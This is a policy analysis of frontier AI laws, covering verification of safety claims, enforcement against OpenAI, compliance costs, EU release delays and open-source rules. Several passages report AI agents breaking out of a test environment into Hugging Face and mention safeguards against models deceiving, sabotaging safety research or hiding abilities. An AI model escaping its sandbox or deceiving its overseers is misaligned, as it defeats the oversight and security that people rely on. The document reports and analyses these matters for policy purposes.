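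Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance. Some news reports, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), presented the requests to more than 30 companies mainly as a response to the summer's security incidents. If Mondaq's account is right, most of the requests were about a missing training-data summary, and a missing document is the easiest failure to detect.

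A request does not mean a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the recipients, so outsiders could not compare the replies with what those companies had published.

The Commission is also preparing to rely less on what companies report. It is building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and can draw on recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts. Until those environments work, its power to evaluate models depends on outside specialists and the companies' cooperation.

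### What makes company accounts checkable

Investors can rely on a company's accounts to a reasonable degree for three reasons. Accountants follow common standards, so two of them should classify the same payment in the same way. The accounts are based on itemised records, many of which have a counterpart outside the company, such as a bank statement or a supplier's invoice. And auditors can lose their licences or face lawsuits if they carelessly approve false accounts.

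| Feature | Company accounts | AI compute and cost records | AI safety records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Yes | Partly; the EU has guidelines for counting compute | No; each developer writes its own framework |
| Itemised records | Yes | Usually, for internal planning | Test logs, in varying detail |
| Outside counterpart | Banks, customers, suppliers | Cloud bills, chip purchases, electricity use | Rarely |
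| Liable auditor | Yes | Only for total spending in the company's accounts | Not yet; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |

An auditor could therefore check what a model cost far more easily than whether it is dangerous. If a developer understated its compute by half, its cloud bill or electricity use would probably reveal the discrepancy, but no bank or supplier would have a copy of the 34 percent result if the developer deleted it. No American law requires it, but a developer could create an outside record by sending the log of each safety test to an independent body as soon as the test ended, before managers had seen the result.

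Accounting also shows how audits can fail when the audited company pays for them. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so objecting to Enron's accounts could have cost it both fees. Enron went bankrupt the following year after its hidden debts became public. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years and had reportedly accepted a trustee's documents without asking the bank directly. An auditor of an AI developer would make the same mistake if it accepted the developer's summary of its logs without checking the logs themselves.

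After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a bigger change with auditors of factory pollution. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

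It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers to frontier AI developers and pay the verifiers from a fee on those developers, because the conflict of interest could be worse in frontier AI than in accounting. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably contain about five companies, so a verifier that lost one client would lose about a fifth of the market. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether auditors remain independent of developers.

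In the White House accord of September 2026, executives of six technology companies promised "robust internal controls," a term from accounting. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary statement of principles. The accord also relies on external auditing, which SB 53 does not require, so a company that followed it could face more outside checking than California demands. But the accord lacks the legal force that makes financial audits valuable, because signatories can ignore it without being fined. A company that claimed to comply while ignoring the accord might still face a claim for deceiving customers under laws that aren't specific to AI.

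### Claimed breaches and enforcement so far

The best-known claim that a developer broke its own framework came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

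OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report for the new model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

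Neither side disputed the framework's existence or wording, only its meaning, so an auditor with full access could not have settled the matter from the logs alone. The exemption for good-faith statements may not help OpenAI here, because SB 53 lists failure to comply with a framework as a separate violation. A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it. Lawmakers could apply that principle to frameworks, which would reward precise drafting but might also lead companies to promise less.

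The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No public action on the complaint is known. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

Officials have been much more active since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July:

- On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accuses the company of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment really was isolated.
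- On 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena, in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).
- At the end of September, around the time of California's subpoena, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies, according to Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

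California's November lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim much like the Midas Project's. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. But the complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those older laws suit the state's aims better because, Associated Press reports, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

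So far, the state's main enforcement action on frontier AI has relied mostly on powers the state had before SB 53. The act may still have helped in ways that nobody outside the government can see, because incident reports filed under it are confidential.

### Whether agencies can use what they receive

California's attorney general probably has the strongest powers of any US body that receives or enforces these documents, but even his subpoenas to OpenAI have produced little detail, according to the complaint. Full answers would also take a lot of work to examine. If one investigator needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents, examining them all would take about three years.

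California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It was setting up a programme for AI oversight and accountability, according to a Reuters interview relayed in Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The office also investigates chatbots that harm children and tools that make sexual images, so frontier safety is only one of the areas that need the new staff.

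The Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position. According to the guide for company lawyers, its official reporting system was still not ready in early 2026, after the reporting duties had begun, so it was giving companies contact details instead. The system now exists, and the Office has at least some specialist knowledge, since Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, has joined it. But the Office has no general power to inspect a company or test its models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for spreading its functions among existing agencies instead of creating a dedicated regulator.

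A federal office would not necessarily be better at checking developers' claims. The July text of the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for the new Under Secretary for AI Security and gives the office no power to subpoena documents. The registration fee might pay for some staff, but an official who doubted an incident report could only ask the company for more information. American aviation separates confidential reporting from accident investigation, and its investigators can demand evidence. Congress could adopt the same separation for AI by creating a small investigative team with clear subpoena power.

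Access to a developer's documents does not help a regulator with an incident that the developer has not noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, so an auditor would have had to test the company's monitoring as well as read its incident reports.

### The objection that filing replaces safety work

Critics of documentation rules worry that companies will treat the document as the goal. Safety specialists would spend their time on wording and legal review, managers would check whether the form was complete, and a tidy file would reassure people about a model that nobody had tested hard enough. SB 53 lends this objection some support. Stanford Law School's analysis finds that the act produces plenty of disclosure but provides no way to check that anyone understands it.

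A duty to report test results creates pressure to run the tests only if someone might ask for the logs. The usual argument is that a company cannot honestly summarize a test it has not run, but if nobody is likely to ask for the logs, a vague paragraph takes less work than a good test and satisfies the law equally well. Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has increased or reduced the time developers spend on testing, and this would be hard to measure because their internal records are confidential.

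The objection is therefore a good reason to change what companies file. A list of every safety test, with its date, model version and score, would take little writing if the testing software produced it. An auditor could pick five entries at random and rerun those tests. Twenty pages on the company's approach to risk would take much longer to write and give the auditor far less to check.

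## What compliance costs developers

Published estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide to the cost of today's frontier AI laws. The most relevant are for a survey that the US government abandoned and a New York bill that lawmakers later rewrote, while the most detailed come from privacy law. They still give some idea of which duties are expensive and which companies would notice the expense.

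### Kinds of cost

Staff time is the easiest cost to count. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises a developer to set up a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, compare its current practice with the statute, and draft a framework, keeping a record of each version. Much of this work happens once, but a large developer must also review its framework every year and write a transparency report for each new frontier model. Outside lawyers and auditors are a further expense, and usually cost more per hour than the company's own staff.

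Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than writing the required report. If a model would earn $2 billion a year, a week's delay costs about $38 million in sales, although some customers would buy later. SB 53 has no waiting period, so it delays a release only if the model is ready before the report.

A developer may also lose trade secrets, as xAI argues in its lawsuit over California's training-data law. Nobody can reliably price this loss in advance, because it depends on what rivals learn and how they use it. Legal risk is similarly hard to price. It includes fines, the expense of answering an investigation, and the chance that someone will use a published admission against the company in another case.

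A law's compliance cost includes only the work a developer would not otherwise have done. If a company already spends 3,000 hours testing a model and 200 hours writing a system card, and SB 53 adds 150 hours of legal review and filing, the compliance cost is those 150 hours, not the full 3,350. A competitor that had never tested its models would need far more time to produce a comparable report.

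Supporters of frontier laws use this distinction to argue that the laws cost developers little. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, saying it would "not require many changes" from most AI companies. But a law that changes little also brings little immediate benefit. Bores answered that the act would remove the economic incentive to cut corners or abandon a safety plan. If he is right, part of the cost also comes later, when the law stops a company from dropping an expensive test, and estimates of first-year paperwork don't include that cost.

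### Official estimates

The US Commerce Department estimated in September 2024 that its proposed survey of frontier developers would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) gives no dollar figure and does not explain how officials estimated the hours. They expected the survey to cover zero to 15 companies. The average would be 1,000 hours per company if there were five, and 333 hours if there were 15, or about $33,000 each at $100 an hour.

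A company with nothing new to report in the survey could have sent a short notice saying so. But officials could have required companies to make corrections within 14 days and answer follow-up questions within seven. A company that stopped all large training runs would have had to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

Three trade groups told the department that its estimate of 5,000 hours for all companies combined was much too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The highest figure in the article came from the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who guessed that compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $100 an hour, that is 5,700 to 8,155 hours for each company, which exceeds the department's estimate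 for all of them. She does not run a frontier laboratory, and the article doesn't explain how she reached her figure.

California's most detailed assessment, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), estimated the cost of proposed privacy rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments for personal data, and automated decisions about people in areas such as employment and housing. It counted only the "regulatory delta," the work beyond what existing law required.

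The cost estimate for a risk assessment assumes 120 hours of work, a figure based on conversations with people in industry. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per company. A complete risk assessment usually takes several employees months, so the full cost would be much higher. There was no comparable industry figure for automated decisions, so that estimate assumes a software developer would work on compliance for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, for a total of $21,874 to $32,810.

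The whole package of California rules would have cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. Critics of AI regulation could easily misuse this figure, because the law covers about 52,000 businesses and only a handful of companies train frontier models. After the state narrowed the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* cut the ten-year estimate from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Much of the reduction came from covering fewer businesses. The number expected to fall under the rules on automated decisions dropped from about 30,500, the average of the original assessment's three scenarios, to 5,233, while the hours needed for a risk assessment fell by only 10 percent.

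In the final estimate, cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent of the ten-year cost and risk assessments for 13 percent. The comparison is rough because the two duties cover different numbers of businesses, but it suggests that an independent audit can cost much more than a written assessment. Illinois's audits may therefore add more to a frontier developer's costs than all the reports that California requires.

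The same state estimate puts the benefits at $282 billion over ten years, including $111 billion in the tenth year alone, almost entirely from less cybercrime. Californians reported about $2.2 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2023. Many victims never report their losses, but the tenth-year benefit is about fifty times the reported total, which is a reason to trust the benefit figures even less than the cost figures.

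The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures rest mainly on estimates of how long each task takes and what the staff earn. The assessment does not cover the cost of the documentation that frontier developers must now keep, because lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later.

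### Checking the estimates with language models

Rinehart doubted the official figures, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need to comply. In June 2025 he did the same for the RAISE Act, then still a bill. That is the only published estimate here for a frontier safety law.

| Rule | Does it concern frontier models? | Official hours per company, first year | Language models' estimates |
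|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department survey | Yes | 333, if 15 companies share the total | ChatGPT 280; Grok 380; Claude 1,140 |
| California risk assessment | No | 120 | ChatGPT 90–250; Claude and Grok 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | No | 240–360 | ChatGPT 80–300; Claude and Grok 450–730 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Yes | None | 1,070–2,810 across the models |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Rinehart's claim that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. Two of the three models gave answers close to the Commerce figure, and ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one. An answer from a model playing a compliance officer may also include all the work involved, while California's economists counted only the work the new rules added. Nobody has compared any of these answers with the hours a real company recorded.

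The models' estimates were closer together for later years. California's economists assumed that a risk assessment would take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, but all three models' estimates were 40 hours or more. The higher estimates are plausible, because companies have to update the documents as their products and staff change.

Rinehart's ten-year totals are much harder to accept. He uses the official inputs to estimate the present value of the risk assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion. But those inputs are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or no more than $765 million over ten years. The state's final figure is $621 million.

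The models' estimates for the RAISE Act fall to between 280 and 1,600 hours a year after the first year. If staff and lawyers cost an average of $200 an hour, compliance in the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. That is at most about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, the threshold for the final law's main duties.

The bill given to the models was also stricter than the law New York will enforce. It required regular outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Rinehart asked why a developer that passed an audit should also have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. Governor Hochul raised a related concern when she signed the act, writing that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements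 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague duties cost more to follow because lawyers have to guess what a regulator will accept, and cautious companies prepare for the strictest reading.

### A fixed bill for large and small developers

Some compliance work takes about the same time whatever the size of the company. Suppose a law costs every covered developer $1 million. That is 0.7 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run, which is roughly what 10^26 operations cost at $2 per chip-hour, and 20 percent of the cost of a $5 million project.

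A lawmaker can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold:

Smallest project to cover = compliance bill ÷ largest acceptable share

If compliance costs $1 million and the acceptable share of a project's budget is 1 percent, the law should cover only projects above $100 million. If simpler forms reduced the compliance cost to $300,000, the threshold could fall to $30 million while keeping the same 1 percent limit. A law with a low threshold therefore needs lighter requirements, which is a reason to tier requirements by project size.

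American frontier laws largely avoid the 20 percent problem because they exempt the $5 million project. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, far below the 10^26 threshold. The RAISE Act bill included a $5 million compute threshold, but its separate $100 million spending test would still have exempted small start-ups. The campaign against the bill tended to obscure this. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* claimed that the act would "crush small startups" with compliance burdens. The AI Alliance, whose founders include IBM and Meta, called it far more onerous than any established framework in the world and drew attention to the $5 million threshold.

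Small companies could still bear some costs indirectly. A bank that buys an AI product from a start-up may ask for the same documents it gets from OpenAI or Google, even though no law requires the start-up to produce them. Investors may ask too, if they expect the company to grow past a regulatory threshold. Meeting these requests probably costs less than complying with a legal duty, since the start-up can negotiate them and faces no fine.

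Among the companies the laws cover, those with several models can spread fixed compliance costs across them. Suppose that $600,000 of the $1 million pays for company-wide work such as the framework, and $400,000 pays for the reports on one model. A newcomer that spends $140 million training one model would pay 0.7 percent of that amount for compliance. An established company with five such models would pay $2.6 million on $700 million of training, or just under 0.4 percent. This difference is trivial next to the price of chips, so documentation costs at this scale are unlikely to determine which companies can compete.

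Compliance could take a larger share of revenue under the FRONTIER Act, because a company could become a large developer with only $50 million in revenue over three years. A $1 million annual bill would be 6 percent of that company's average annual revenue. But the company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the same period, so the bill would be at most about 0.3 percent of its average annual spending. Spending is the better measure for a company funded by investors. A yearly audit could cost more than this example assumes, but it would have to cost many times more to threaten such a company.

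### Delayed releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the AI governance research institute GovAI, provides the best evidence on delay. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason when it did not.

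Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Only one delay in the EU, and none in the UK, affected the very best model. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, though software developers could use the model from the start.

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively attributed 56 of these (82 percent) mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. That leaves three without a clear main cause.

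Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text products. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are similar. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models, so uncertainty about the rules may matter as much as their strictness.

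The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. This is only mildly reassuring, because the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market, but they restricted some models to selected customers, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

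The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and its attributions depend partly on what companies chose to say. A company that is not ready to launch has some reason to blame regulators. Because the study measures delay against the American release date, it also cannot detect a law that delays a model everywhere, as a California rule such as SB 53 might. Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 has done so.

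A company can also leave a market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that companies may quit the UK if it demands things they do not already do, and that the larger EU market has more power to set standards. California has one advantage over both. Several leading developers have their headquarters there, so a company could hardly escape SB 53 by declining to sell to Californians.

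### One national rule or several state laws

A second state law can add almost no compliance work or almost as much as the first, depending on how closely the two match. Suppose complying with one law takes a developer 2,000 hours. If nine other states copy it and each adds 100 hours of checking and filing, the total is 2,900 hours. If those states write their own versions and the developer has to redo half the work for each one, the total is 11,000 hours.

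So far the frontier laws resemble the cheaper case. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's original act differed a good deal from California's, but lawmakers introduced an amendment in January 2026, and it was signed by March. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this a "remarkably rapid" example of California's influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in February that developers were not yet facing the heavy extra burden that supporters of a federal override had predicted.

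The laws still differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes New York's act as another unique state standard and notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write its own rules. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the differences as modest. A company can often handle them by following the stricter rule everywhere, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's audit adds more work, but a developer would pay for most of it only once, even if other states required the same audit.

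The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, makes the main industry case for a single rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its president, Matt Schruers, warned at a debate on 1 December that states could define AI products differently, that small businesses would bear especially heavy costs, and that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. His example of a direct conflict was online age checks, where a law may require a company to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information it can collect to do so. That would be a serious problem, but it does not concern frontier documentation, and there is no apparent conflict of this kind between California's and New York's frontier laws.

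In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth, and compliance costs for developers are at most a small part of it. If the government collects about 17 cents in tax from each extra dollar of output, $561 billion in revenue implies that state laws would otherwise hold back $3.3 trillion of output.

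CCIA's estimate is a lot to attribute to state AI laws, and it relies on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The analysis counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only two of the laws enacted that year, California's and New York's, were the frontier safety laws described here. Even if the estimate were right about state AI laws in general, it would be of almost no use in estimating the cost of asking a few large developers for safety reports.

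Opponents of a broad override want Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. Alan Butler, who directs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in the same debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." In the summer 2026 incidents, agents did things that a law signed less than a year earlier did not clearly require anyone to report, which supports his objection.

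Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. That division would make frontier safety mostly a federal subject, but he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports because Congress has not acted. None of the three speakers expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

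A federal minimum would not give companies the certainty they want, because any state could add a requirement later. But much of the duplicated cost comes from filing similar information in different forms, and Congress could remove that cost without limiting what states may ask. Developers could file one report that every state accepted, with a supplement for any extra questions. SB 53's provision for accepting compliance with federal incident rules already works similarly.

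### Developers' own positions

The leading developers disagree about how much of this burden is acceptable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it in September 2025, but said it would prefer a federal standard. Meta called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a federal safety-testing agreement. That would have saved OpenAI some duplicate work, but also let a company replace a state duty with a voluntary commitment.

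OpenAI's later proposal for compulsory monitoring during training and tests would cost companies more than paperwork does, because they would have to build and staff the monitoring systems. A large developer that already has such systems would pay little extra, while a rival without them would pay a lot. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the proposal, but it would also address a failure that OpenAI itself experienced.

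The EU's Code of Practice drew more resistance. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that slow approvals or requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back European AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These objections concern delay, trade secrets and legal risk much more than staff hours, which fits the figures above. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, 2,000 hours of writing is a negligible expense, but a postponed launch or a statement that could later be used against it in court may matter a great deal.

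Endorsements from large developers are good evidence that they can afford to comply with SB 53, but weak evidence about whether other developers can. The law exempts most smaller competitors, so it is hard to argue that large developers support it to burden them, as critics sometimes suspect when such companies back regulation. That suspicion would be more reasonable if lawmakers lowered the thresholds without also reducing the paperwork.

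## What the rules mean for open-source projects

Lawmakers wrote the frontier AI laws mainly for a company that trains a model, tests it, sells access to it and monitors how customers use it. In open-source AI, this work is split among the company that publishes the weights, the website that hosts them and the people who fine-tune copies. Each has only some of the records a regulator might want, and whoever is legally responsible may not have the ones the regulator needs.

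In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, use, change and share the code. AI developers often use the phrase for any model with downloadable weights, even if they keep the training data secret or restrict what users may do. The EU's exemption for open-source models covers only those whose licence lets anyone access, use, change and share them.

### Records and responsibility

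A company that releases a large open-weight model has the same kinds of compute logs, accounts and test results as a company that keeps its weights private, but after release nobody can track how all the downloaded copies are used. A company that runs its own model can search its logs for misuse. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so an open-weight developer may never have to report an incident that a closed developer would have found.

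| Group | Records it has | Records it lacks | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company releasing a large open-weight model | Compute, spending, data, tests | Use of downloaded copies | The same filings as a closed developer of its size |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data, compute and tests | The original model's data and often its compute | A data summary in California; EU duties only after very heavy training |
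| Host, such as Hugging Face | Upload dates, versions, download counts | Training and test records | Generally nothing under these laws |
| Volunteer or academic group | Model size and amount of data | Often a single set of accounts | Usually the coordinator answers in the EU; unclear in California |

Hosts would also have had no duties under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, unless they developed a covered model or ran a very large computing cluster, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. A host's records could still help a regulator confirm which version of a model a developer released and when.

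Ordinary negligence law applies to all four groups. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that people can already sue a developer of any size if its model contributes to harm. SB 53 penalizes failures such as not publishing a report, but it does not make a developer pay for what someone else does with a fine-tuned copy of its model.

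### Fine-tuning under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have gone further, so it had to specify who was responsible for a modified model. Under the final text, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and that computing cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on the full duties of a developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for anything smaller.

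In June 2024 the bill had only the limit on operations, which a state agency could have changed from 2027, according to the California Assembly's analysis. In August the sponsors added the $10 million floor, which no agency could change. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, another change made for open models would have counted only a person's own fine-tuning, because someone who downloads a model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had.

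At the prices of the time, the $10 million floor would hardly have mattered. It takes about 21 million chip-hours to perform 3 × 10^25 operations on chips like those in the earlier examples at 40 percent utilisation, or $42 million at $2 an hour. The floor would have made a difference only if the price had dropped below 48 cents an hour or the agency had lowered the limit on operations. Mowshowitz expected that many operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. At the August 2026 rental price of about $3 an hour, they cost about $63 million, although newer chips may do the work for less.

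The final text also had an apparent drafting mistake. It applied the term "covered model derivative" to copies with lighter fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 to stop it refusing dangerous requests would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The sponsors' summary counts any modified version as a derivative, which is probably what the sponsors meant.

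### The dispute over open releases

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned its shutdown requirement, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Stanford computer scientist Li (2024) warned that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might later disappear.

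Wiener had said in July that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's possession. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August 2024 that the bill did not say so, because it mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives and not for the covered model itself. The firm had a point, since the California Assembly's analysis had the same gap in its summary of the definition, even though it told the open-source community to "rest easy" about a kill switch. The final text closed the gap by limiting shutdown to covered models "controlled by a developer." *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) supported this exception as a way to make compliance possible for open-source developers.

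Critics also feared that the developer of an open model would have to answer for other people's misuse. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in *Blenders versus bombs, or why California's proposed AI law is bad* that no developer could ensure that people would never use its model to cause great damage. House Science Committee Democrats predicted in a published letter to Wiener that developers would stop releasing open models. Start-ups worried especially about Meta, whose free models many of them relied on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California," as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so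 hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports.

Most of these objections came before the amendments of 15 August, which answered some of them. The sponsors replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the familiar legal standard of reasonable care. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had called the earlier phrase open-ended. The sponsors also made clear that a developer would be responsible only for harm it had caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, the developer of a model that a criminal modified would not be liable if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

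But the original developer would still have been responsible for cheap fine-tuning by others. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning it, even a suspicious customer it could have refused if it ran the model itself. Before release, the developer would have had to test what the model could do with its safeguards removed, and keep the weights private if the risk was unreasonable. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would remain a significant burden. Bengio agreed that compliance would not be a "trivial box-checking exercise" for much more advanced models, but thought the effort justified because nobody can withdraw an open model once it turns out to be harmful.

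SB 1047 would have been harder on open releases than on closed ones, as its critics said, though its sponsors were right that it would not have banned open releases. A stricter test before an irreversible release seems reasonable for a model that could help kill thousands of people. The bill's weakness was that there was no agreed way to decide when the risk was too high.

Academic researchers had less reason to worry. Li conceded that their models fell below the threshold, but she feared that better-funded universities would one day cross it. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that she had not made clear how many of the duties applied only to very large training runs. The bill measured spending on computing for a single model, so the many start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz said had raised over $100 million for training would not necessarily have crossed the threshold.

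SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because it has no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. According to the California Assembly, late amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A company that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must write the same transparency report as a company that sells access to such a model.

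### The European exemption

The EU's threshold is much lower. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission raised the threshold from an earlier proposal because the examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and were models it did not consider typical of those the law was meant to cover. A non-profit that releases a model above the threshold in the EU still has duties.

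Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for officials or write documentation for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, providers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model.

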